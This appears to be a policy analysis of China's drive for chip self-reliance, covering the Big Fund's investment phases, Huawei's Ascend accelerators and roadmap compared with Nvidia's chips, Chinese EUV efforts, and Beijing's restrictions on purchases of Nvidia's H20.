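The electronics plan refers to "solving choke points". Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the aim was an industry that "cannot be easily crippled" and "has backups". Ma Jihua, another analyst in the same article, expected the current choke points to become a main source of new exports. China exported $201.9 billion of chips in 2025. Both men were speaking to a state newspaper and neither wrote the plan, but their comments show that one policy can serve both to protect the industry from disruption and to increase exports.

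### How the Big Fund works

The 2014 guidelines also created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. Planners initially wanted 120 billion yuan to ease chipmakers' shortage of funding, DIGITIMES reported that July. The first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan.

The fund buys shares in chip companies. The companies get cash they never have to repay, and the fund gets a claim on future profits and can sell the shares later. If a company fails, the fund loses its money along with the other owners. The finance ministry, state-owned companies and large state banks provide the capital, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. In the third phase, the six largest state banks pledged 114 billion yuan, about a third of the total, and told their shareholders that they expected to contribute it over ten years.

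The Big Fund holds its stakes longer than private investors typically do. The first phase was to invest for about five years and recover its money over the next five, with a possible five-year extension. The third phase is registered for 15 years, until 2039.

In June 2026 the Big Fund exchanged an early investment in SMNC, a Beijing subsidiary of the foundry SMIC, for shares in SMIC. SMIC issued 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan, for the 49 percent of SMNC held by the fund and four other minority owners. The deal made the fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder, Cao (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The exchange put no new cash into SMIC, though Cao took it as a sign that Beijing still relies on the fund's money to expand the industry. The fund now holds shares in a listed company, which are easier to sell than a stake in an unlisted factory when it wants its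 money back.

Each phase of the Big Fund has been larger than the last, and the third is slightly larger than the first two combined, but the industry has grown faster. The table compares each phase with a year of Chinese chip sales from about the same time. The sales figures are the 2014 guidelines' goal for 2015, the 2018 total in SEMI's *复盘国家大基金投资路线* (a Chinese securities firm's review of the first phase), and a 2024 total calculated from the 2025 sales and growth rate in Global Times.

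| Phase | Set up | Capital (billion yuan) | A year's chip sales (billion yuan) | Capital as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 | 350 (goal for 2015) | 40% |
| II | 2019 | 204 | 653 (2018) | 31% |
| III | 2024 | 344 | 1,442 (2024) | 24% |

The fund shrank relative to the industry while American controls tightened, so the headline figure of 344 billion yuan is poor evidence of rising alarm in Beijing. The relative decline does not mean that Beijing grew less worried, since a bigger industry can pay for more of its own investment and the state also supports it in other ways.

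Local governments supply much of the rest. The 2014 guidelines invited them to set up their own chip funds and told state banks to lend more to the industry. By 2016 provincial funds offered tens of billions of dollars on top of the national fund, according to a note by the law firm King & Spalding, *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry* (2016). Local governments also provide land, electricity and water. Blaugher and colleagues put all state-led investment in chips between 2014 and 2024 at more than $150 billion. The first two phases of the Big Fund raised about $50 billion, so roughly two-thirds of the state's money seems to have come from outside the fund.

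State-led investment averaged about $15 billion a year over the decade, so the third phase, at $47.5 billion, equals about three years of that investment. If the other shareholders pay in over ten years, as the banks plan to, the phase will provide about 34 billion yuan a year.

Other state investors have since joined in. In July 2026 China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced a 5 billion yuan chip fund (Feng 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). The Party's main theoretical journal had just run three articles by the head of a state investment company, who argued that "patient capital", money that can wait years for a return, would strengthen China in its rivalry with other great powers.

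### Where the third phase has gone

The first phase backed 23 companies across the industry. It put factories first, as the guidelines required, but also bought stakes in the equipment maker NAURA and the design-software company Empyrean. The second phase continued to favour factories, and its largest investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC. The third has moved towards the parts of the industry where China depends most on foreign suppliers. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), which draws on Chinese trade media, describes three lines of investment.

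- Equipment and materials: this has been the most active line. One deal put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, which makes machines for hybrid bonding, a way of joining stacked chips directly to each other. Makers of high-bandwidth memory need such machines.
- Packaging and design components: this line has moved slowly, with only two disclosed deals by August 2026. One was an 18 percent stake in Anhui Juhe Microelectronics, which packages several small chips as one.
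- AI computing: the companies include YunSilicon, which makes chips for connecting processors to each other, and TsingMicro, whose chips do calculations inside their memory.

The third phase also launched a separate 60 billion yuan fund for AI in January 2025. That June, DIGITIMES reported that the main fund would concentrate on lithography and chip-design software to counter American restrictions. TrendForce's list of major deals a year later included no lithography company. The deals with published prices are a few hundred million yuan each, which is small for a fund of this size. The 344 billion yuan is a commitment, and much of it is probably still unspent.

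The emphasis may be changing again. In November 2026 DIGITIMES reported that the third phase was shifting from targeted investments to large factories for 12-inch wafers, the size used for most advanced chips, and to buying equipment companies. In March it had reported that the Big Fund invested $362 million in Galbot, a maker of humanoid robots. Although robots use chips, American restrictions on chip supply don't explain that investment, which looks like ordinary industrial policy.

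### The memory maker CXMT

The Big Fund itself may provide little of a chipmaker's funding, as with ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). The company started in 2016 in Hefei, an inland provincial capital, to make DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and phones. The city's state-owned investors financed about 80 percent of its first project. The second phase of the Big Fund directly owns about 8.7 percent of the company, according to TrendForce.

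CXMT had net losses of 21.13 billion yuan between 2023 and 2025 as it expanded, and spent 185.2 billion on research, factories and equipment, about twice its revenue, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. That spending was equal to more than half of what the whole third phase of the Big Fund will invest. By 2025 CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and it is now trying to produce high-bandwidth memory for AI accelerators.

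Hefei seems to have backed CXMT more for local growth than for security, though private investors would rarely accept such losses for so long. In 2016 nobody was restricting China's supply of DRAM, which Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron sold as a commodity. Hefei's government also had its own reasons to invest, since chip-related companies bring jobs and tax revenue, and more than 500 now operate in the city. Its spending is better evidence of how a city expects to grow than of what the leadership in Beijing expects from Washington.

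CXMT has since become an investor itself. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it took the largest share, 30 percent, of a new 3.91 billion yuan fund for advanced technology, whose other backers include Alibaba, the toolmaker AMEC and a Shanghai state fund. Alibaba is helping to fund domestic supply even though it would also like to buy Nvidia's chips.

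### Corruption and failed projects

In July 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, a former head of Sino IC Capital, the company that managed the fund's investments. Local projects also went wrong. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, which relied on district government support, promised 128 billion yuan of investment and advanced chips but shut down in 2021 before producing any. In 2025 DIGITIMES described the collapse of Jian Wen Lu Semiconductor, once a promising Chinese maker of 5G components.

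Waste and theft make a domestic industry more expensive, so in the threshold model Beijing would keep building only if it feared a cut-off more or had some other motive. Less than two years after the investigations, it set up a third phase larger than the first two combined. Greater fear is a plausible explanation, because by then Washington had restricted advanced chips and tools for the whole country. But a government that wanted a chip industry in any case could have replaced the managers and carried on, and the third phase's division into separate lines under different managers fits that explanation too.

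### Did American controls cause the drive?

China's drive for self-reliance in chips predates the US export controls, with national policies in 2000, 2011 and 2014. The 2015 roadmap recommended expanding the national fund or setting up "phase II and phase III funds", which followed in 2019 and 2024. It also listed EUV lithography machines among the equipment for China to develop, seven years before the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to the whole country. The State Council renewed its chip policy in August 2020 (SESEC, 2020), continuing a pattern of one such policy roughly every ten years.

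It is harder to tell whether the controls sped up the drive. *Made in China 2025* (2026), from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, concludes that foreign restrictions between 2018 and 2020 triggered a push to localise equipment and materials. At first sight, the self-sufficiency figures support this. On IC Insights' measure, China gained about 6 percentage points in the ten years to 2020, while estimates from Blaugher and colleagues imply about 13 points in the next five.

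Part of that jump would have happened without the controls. A chip factory takes years to build and fill with orders, so some of the gains after 2020 came from money the state had committed before the main controls. Much of the new capacity also makes older chips, which Washington has mostly not restricted. Blaugher and colleagues think the controls probably delayed China in the advanced chips they target.

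The better evidence for acceleration concerns customers. In 2014 planners complained that the industry was out of touch with market demand, and the later review of the fund's first phase found that Chinese chip designers still struggled to get their chips into better phones and computers. The state could pay for factories, but phone makers had little reason to choose Chinese chips over better foreign ones until foreign supply became unreliable. This fits the rise in Chinese companies' research spending that Clayton and colleagues found.

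Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a shortage caused by the United States would expand the market for Huawei and lead it to invest more. The argument's weak point is its implication that selling China more chips would make it invest less. Nine months after Washington approved the H200, the electronics plan still put chips at the top of its list. Sales might yet reduce what private companies spend on Chinese alternatives, but they do not seem to have changed the state's plans.

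The fund and the plans are therefore evidence against the bargaining reading. Beijing could have offered to slow them in return for better chips, and nothing in the published plans ties them to American concessions. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Washington was tightening other rules at the same time. In May 2026, for example, it issued new guidance on licences for AI chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The fund would also respond slowly to any change in policy, since it raises money every five years and spends it over many more.

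The three remaining readings are harder to tell apart. The early start supports the reading that China wanted self-reliance for its own sake. The third phase's move into equipment, memory-stacking machines and AI chips supports insurance, because another cut-off would hurt most in those areas. A government that expected permanent exclusion would buy the same things and would also try to build the entire supply chain, as the September 2026 plan proposes. But the 2014 guidelines had already covered design, manufacturing, packaging, equipment and materials, when Beijing was inviting foreign chipmakers to build factories in China.

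## Huawei's Ascend chips and the limits on making them

China's independence in AI depends on how many good accelerators its factories produce. Huawei makes more of them than any other Chinese firm. Global Times reported that IDC, a market research firm, counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Huawei admits that it can't make enough to meet domestic demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

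### A processor designed around shortages

Huawei's current accelerator is the Ascend 950. Like the 910C before it, it has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, mounted beside its memory. Each die measures about 400 square millimetres, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, thinks Huawei shrank the dies because SMIC now has to make them, whereas TSMC made many of those in the 910C. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got round American controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that TSMC made nearly three million dies for the Ascend line in total. A teardown of the 910C also found South Korean memory. Much of what looked like Chinese production in 2025 therefore relied on foreign parts, though the chips were designed in China.

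The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out in December 2025 that the 950 would have less raw processing power than the 910C, according to Huawei's figures, and suggested that Chinese factories were struggling. The smaller dies support this explanation, but the comparison makes the 950 look worse than it is. AI developers increasingly store numbers in eight bits (FP8) or four bits (FP4) instead of 16, which loses some precision but lets a chip do more calculations per second. Unlike the 910C, the 950 has hardware for both formats.

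Huawei is releasing two versions of the 950 because it is short of fast memory. A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole request at once, which is mostly arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer piece by piece and has to read its weights from memory again each time, so memory speed matters more. The 950PR, on sale since early 2026, is for prefill and has slower memory, at 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT, due at the end of 2026, is for decode and training, and its memory moves 4 terabytes a second. Huawei describes both kinds of memory as its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI judged from a purported photograph of the 950PR that its memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM and is probably closer to LPDDR, a cheaper kind.

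Both versions do about half as much FP8 arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

### Printing fine patterns with older light

Without EUV, SMIC has to print the densest layers of each die in several passes, splitting each pattern into two or more sparser ones. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, exposes the first pattern and etches it into the surface. It then coats the wafer again and prints the second pattern so that its lines fall in the gaps left by the first. Each pass has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. If it doesn't, wires touch where they should be separate or fail to connect where they should meet.

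Repeated patterning lowers yield, the share of chips that work, because every extra pass is another chance to ruin the chip. If it added 30 critical steps and 99 percent of chips survived each one, about 74 percent would survive all 30. The extra passes also take up machine time, so a factory with the same equipment finishes fewer wafers.

Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone processors worked, the same defect density would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same calculation, about 18 percent of dies the size of the 910C's would work, compared with about 35 percent of dies the size of the 950's. Huawei would then get roughly twice as much usable silicon from each wafer by making the smaller dies. The 70 percent is an assumption, and the real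 losses are probably smaller because chipmakers can often switch off the faulty part of a large die and sell the rest.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030, since both companies are improving at about the same rate.

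### Memory and packaging

Memory limits Huawei's output in 2026 more than the supply of dies does. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. They have also turned to the grey market, where HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay, according to *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

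The shortage has weakened one of the better arguments for Ascend chips, their price. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000. At that price, Nvidia's B300, which costs about $40,000, provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,500) for a 950DT card, which would raise the ratio to more than six. The comparison is rough, because the price of a card includes other components, and Chinese buyers often cannot get a B300 at its normal price.

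Most of the improvement Huawei has promised will have to come from packaging. The company plans for the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to do 3.6 times as much FP8 arithmetic as the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so Huawei will need larger dies, more of them in each package, or both. A larger package has more connections that can fail, and each failure wastes more silicon and memory.

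China is relatively strong in chip packaging. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and American rules don't cover many of the machines that bond one layer of silicon to another. Huawei wants to use such machines to stack two layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding. It says a folded phone chip in 2026 had 54 percent more transistors per unit of area. Accelerators are much harder to fold because both layers have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the yields in the earlier example, about half of all stacked pairs of phone chips would work, but only about one in a hundred pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028.

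### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. At FP4 precision, 72 of Nvidia's B300s match the computing power of 486 Ascend 950s. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends across 16 racks so that they work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in a single rack. Huawei's newer Atlas 950 design allows for up to 8,192 chips.

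Large systems lose some of this power to communication. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot build a network like that for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a group and eight groups to a full system. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, but data going to a distant chip may have to share links with other traffic. Performance therefore depends on whether programmers can keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in networking, though Huawei does not publish the measurements that would show how well its network performs.

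The larger network also uses more electricity. Links between racks need optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light and back. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 960* reports Huawei's claim that a new kind of optical part will cut the power used for communication by more than 550 kilowatts in a system of 4,096 chips, or about 134 watts per chip. The chips themselves probably add more to electricity use than the network does. To match the B300's efficiency, an Ascend 950 would have to draw only about 15 percent of the B300's power, which is unlikely for a chip made on an older process. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries because it generates plenty of electricity. Ascends make AI more expensive to run there, but the power supply will probably not limit how many Huawei can sell.

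Huawei may be finding the largest systems hard to build. In July 2026 it showed an Atlas 950 with 1,024 accelerators, an eighth of the maximum, and Tom's Hardware could not find the full version on Huawei's website. The newest system, for the Ascend 960, has 4,096 chips, down from 15,488 in an earlier plan. The analyst Rui Ma has said that the smaller size raises questions about Huawei's plans for scaling up, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026).

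### The roadmap to 2029

In September 2026 Huawei announced that the Ascend 960DT, the successor to the 950DT, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The 960PR will follow in the third quarter, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. The table compares each year's main Ascend chip with the Nvidia chip that will probably lead the market that year. One PFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second.

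| Year | Huawei chip | FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Nvidia chip | FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Nvidia's lead at FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 2 | 4 | B300 | 13.5 | 8 | 7 times |
| 2027 | Ascend 960DT | 4 | 9.6 | Rubin | 35 | 22 | 9 times |
| 2028 | Ascend 970 | 14 | 14.4 | Rubin Ultra | 35–70 (estimate) | 22–41 (estimate) | 2.5–5 times |
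| 2029 | Ascend 980 | 28 (preliminary) | 38.4 (preliminary) | Feynman | not published | not published | unknown |

The 2026 row understates Nvidia's lead. Nvidia's first Rubin chips are due in the same quarter as Huawei's 950DT and would be 17.5 times as fast. Epoch AI expected a gap of that size in 2027, apparently because it assumed the 950 would still be Huawei's best chip for most of that year. If the 960DT arrives on time and in quantity, it will halve that gap.

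The sharp narrowing of Nvidia's lead in 2028 may be overstated. Huawei now promises that the Ascend 970 will do 3.6 PFLOPS at FP8 and 14 at FP4. A year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, it promised 4 and 8. The FP8 figure has fallen by a tenth while the FP4 figure has risen by three-quarters, so the change will help inference more than training. If developers using Ascends have to train in FP8 while Nvidia's customers can train in FP4, Nvidia's lead in 2028 would still be between 10 and 19 times. Huawei also has reason to impress its customers, and its roadmap covers chip specifications but not how many chips SMIC can make.

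### Chips made times performance per chip

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output, the newest detailed one, expects the company to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch converts each type into H100 equivalents by comparing rated arithmetic speeds, so a 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8.

| Ascend type | Chips in 2026 | Source of memory | H100s per chip | Total in H100s |
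|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | 1.5 million | | 0.59 on average | 880,000 |

On the same estimate, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, each equivalent to about 3.9 H100s, for a total of 23 million H100 equivalents. That is about 26 times Huawei's 880,000, which is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's total. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each has six to seven times the computing power. At the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's share reaches 6 percent.

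The central figure may be slightly high. It includes 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, yet Downing found that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume in late November. If those chips slip into 2027, Huawei's share for 2026 falls to about 3.3 percent. DeepSeek found that a 910C was worth 0.6 of an H100 in practice, and using that ratio instead of 0.8 lowers the share to about 3.5 percent.

A year earlier, the Council on Foreign Relations had estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would be less than 3 percent of Nvidia's if it made a million chips, and about 4 percent if it made two million. The newer estimate lies between the two. The Council was too pessimistic about Huawei's factories. It treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. Huawei's share still stayed small because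 Nvidia's chips improved quickly.

Other estimates of market share differ because they count different things. Perry World House put Huawei below 1 percent, but it counted only Huawei's 750,000 newest chips and compared them with the output of all its American competitors. A Chinese think tank cited by Global Times estimated that American suppliers had about 94 percent of the world market for AI chips by value in the first half of 2026 and Chinese suppliers had 6 percent, while China accounted for 20 to 30 percent of demand. Global Times is a state newspaper, so it has little reason to understate China's share. The same article cites a forecast of 5 million high-end AI chips shipped in China in 2026, but this probably includes Nvidia's, since IDC's figures imply that all suppliers together shipped about 2 million in the first half.

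### Training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek's first known attempt to train a flagship model on Ascend chips failed. Huawei sent engineers to help with the model, R2, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Software was a large part of the problem. Leading AI companies have used Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, heavily for years, finding and reporting its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature.

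There have been partial successes since. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts an existing model and usually needs far less computing power than building one, so this was a much easier test than the one R2 failed. Perry World House also reports that Zhipu AI, a Chinese startup, has released a model trained on domestic chips.

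DeepSeek's next flagship, V5, will be the most important test so far. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) described the training as a plan, citing a Chinese financial newspaper's industry sources, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) described Ascend 950s as the core hardware for a 2027 run. But a November *Wall Street Journal* report, carried by the Hindustan Times, cited people who said DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascends. Both accounts may be right, since DeepSeek could have begun smaller runs on the chips it has while waiting for the 950DT.

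DeepSeek has also been working on the software. In September, it and Huawei presented programming tools they had developed together on a system of 128 Ascend 950s (Expansión, *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia*, 2026). The tools also support Nvidia's chips, so DeepSeek is making it easier to switch to Huawei while keeping the option to switch back.

Success for V5, or for the Qwen models that Alibaba says it is training on its own chips, would show that Chinese accelerators can train a leading model, but there may still be too few of them to meet demand. In late 2025 the largest American data centre had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. Matching its arithmetic speed would take about 545,000 Ascend 950DTs, more than one and a half times as many as Huawei will probably make in 2026. One of Huawei's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of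 the computing power of the largest American data centre today, according to the Hindustan Times. Global Times reports that Sugon, another Chinese company, opened a cluster in July that can hold more than 100,000 domestic accelerators, but its computing power is hard to judge without knowing their speed.

### Progress on a Chinese EUV machine

An EUV machine would let SMIC print fine patterns in far fewer passes, and China is trying to build one. A team that included former engineers from the Dutch toolmaker ASML finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, using parts from second-hand ASML machines, according to a Reuters investigation described in Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for a working chip is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.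 Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who spoke of withstanding containment, leads the wider programme, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, publicly confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography.

The light source is one of the hardest parts. That autumn a startup called Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype, while commercial machines need roughly 500 watts. The company expects to bring it to market in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that Langdao seems to have measured the light where it is produced, before the losses on the way to the wafer. ASML's early systems had reached about 11 watts by 2012 on a stricter measure, and chipmakers did not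 begin volume production with EUV until around 2019. At the same pace, Langdao's source would lead to volume production in about 2033. China could go faster because it knows the method works, or slower because it lacks ASML's suppliers, such as the German mirror-maker Zeiss.

South Korean experts quoted in The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that Beijing publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless and should be lifted. His explanation fits Langdao's public demonstration better than the Shenzhen project, which is classified and became known through unnamed sources.

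China has been more successful with the older technology. Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026) describes the immersion machines that China began producing in July 2026 as a step towards limited commercial use.

The EUV programme is weaker evidence of Beijing's expectations than its cost and secrecy might suggest. ASML has never been able to sell EUV machines to China, so the government could spend heavily on replacing them and still expect to be able to buy finished chips.

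### Whether the gap is closing or widening

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, disputes this. Chinese commentators tend to share Huang's optimism. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications expert, told Global Times in September 2026 that Chinese technologies had begun to catch up with world standards in most areas and that the momentum was "unstoppable". Nvidia would profit from looser export controls, and Global Times is a state newspaper. The Council on Foreign Relations, which thinks the gap is widening, was arguing for strict controls.

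Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The number of Ascends is rising quickly, from 800,000 in 2025 to perhaps 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei's chips have stayed about three to four years behind in performance per chip, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. The new roadmap might shorten it for some work, since the 960PR should reach 8 PFLOPS at FP4 in 2027, a speed Huawei had previously planned for late 2028. The Hindustan Times report that China is at least ten years behind refers to making the best chips, which depends on machines like ASML's, so it does not contradict the estimate of three to four years.

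Huawei's output is about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, including chips with foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI thinks this could fall to about 1% by 2028 as the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, the share rises from about 0.5% in 2026 to 1% in 2028. Both sides of the debate over self-reliance can therefore cite figures in their favor, since China is becoming less dependent on foreign suppliers while falling further behind Nvidia.

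The reason for Huawei's remaining gap with Nvidia will also shift from memory to chipmaking. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and by 2028 it may have only 11 times as much. But by then Nvidia's chips will have about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times in 2026. More memory factories will not close that difference, because it comes from SMIC's manufacturing process.

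Analysts also disagree about whether export controls help or hurt in the long run. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that they can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, and Perry World House calls them a delaying tactic. Brookings worries that American chips could end up only slightly better than Huawei's, and that other countries would then build their AI on Huawei hardware. Present figures suggest this is some years away, although buyers that Washington refuses to supply may accept a much weaker chip.

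### How long China would have to wait

How long China must wait for domestic substitutes depends on which chips they would have to replace. In early 2027, Huawei's Ascend 960DT should, on paper, match the arithmetic speed of the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Washington allows China to buy. When the Council on Foreign Relations wrote its estimate, Huawei planned to pass the H200 at the end of 2027.

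Matching the quantity will take longer. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that importing three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce annually until 2028 or 2029. Newer estimates give a similar date. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Steady growth between those estimates would pass three million during 2029, so China would wait about three years to replace the chips on offer now. The 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong are equivalent to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026.

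Replacing the best chips available at the time would take much longer. Even the optimistic output figure for 2030 is below Nvidia's output for 2026, and the chips would be several years behind in performance. To match the best chips, SMIC would probably need EUV, or Huawei would have to fold large accelerators successfully while Nvidia did the same with denser silicon. If the Shenzhen machine produces its first chips in 2030 and takes a few more years to reach a factory, China would be without leading chips until the mid-2030s, or later if the Korean experts are right.

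The optimistic scenario implies that Huawei's output will roughly double each year to 2030, but the computing power used for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that rate continued for four years, a leading training run would need about 300 times as much computing power as it does now, while Huawei's output would have grown at most about 20-fold. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba already say that shortages have slowed their research, according to the Hindustan Times.

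These dates affect how the insurance argument applies to China. Against a cut-off that begins in 2027 and lasts a year, a stockpile of Nvidia chips would protect China far better than its home industry could. The home industry becomes useful if a cut-off begins around 2029 or lasts until then. Building it now therefore suggests that Beijing worries more about a long exclusion than about short interruptions, if security is its motive at all. But because the industry takes so long to mature, even a government that thought a long exclusion fairly unlikely might not want to wait for clearer signs of one.

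## How Beijing restricts purchases of Nvidia chips

Beijing has restricted purchases of Nvidia chips twice, first the H20 in 2025 and then the H200 in 2026, even though Huawei cannot make enough accelerators to meet Chinese demand and its chips will trail Nvidia's for years. If Beijing cared only about computing power, it would let Chinese AI companies buy every Nvidia chip that Washington allows. In both cases it discouraged some uses and tolerated others, and which uses it chose to discourage is better evidence of its motives than the fact that it restricted purchases.

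### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 to comply with American limits on what it could sell to China. The chip does far fewer calculations per second than Nvidia's best, so it is poor at training, but its fast memory makes it good at inference. Biden administration officials considered banning the H20 and estimated that running advanced models without it would cost Chinese companies three to six times more, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

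The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China on 9 April 2025, the day it raised tariffs on Chinese imports to 125 percent, by sending Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the chip. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments and lost about $8 billion in orders, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. Rhodium Group noted that by July Washington had still not published a rule to back up the letter, which left the White House free to tighten or relax the restriction during trade talks.

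Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that it had been assured of licences. American officials gave conflicting explanations for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to Chinese deliveries of rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate that the United States would not trade chips for rare earths. Beijing indicated publicly that the H20 was not part of any deal.

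Lutnick also said that Washington was selling China only lower-grade chips, to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and software. Chinese officials found his remarks insulting, according to *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy* (Saari, 2025). Saari links the remarks to the Opium Wars, when Britain forced China to legalise opium.

Beijing also raised security concerns about Nvidia's chips. In May, members of Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, and the idea of a remote "kill switch" was also being discussed. That summer, Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips had such backdoors, and Nvidia denied that they did. The fear had some basis, because Trump officials were exploring location tracking to catch smugglers. But the proposals in Congress concerned later exports and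 were not evidence that the H20 already contained a hidden control.

The first licences arrived in early August, on the condition that Nvidia give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. By then Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending companies notices that discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. Some notices asked companies why they bought the H20 instead of a Chinese chip, whether the purchase was necessary, and whether they had found security problems. Bloomberg's sources said the notices were not an outright ban, but in practice H20 sales to China stopped around August.

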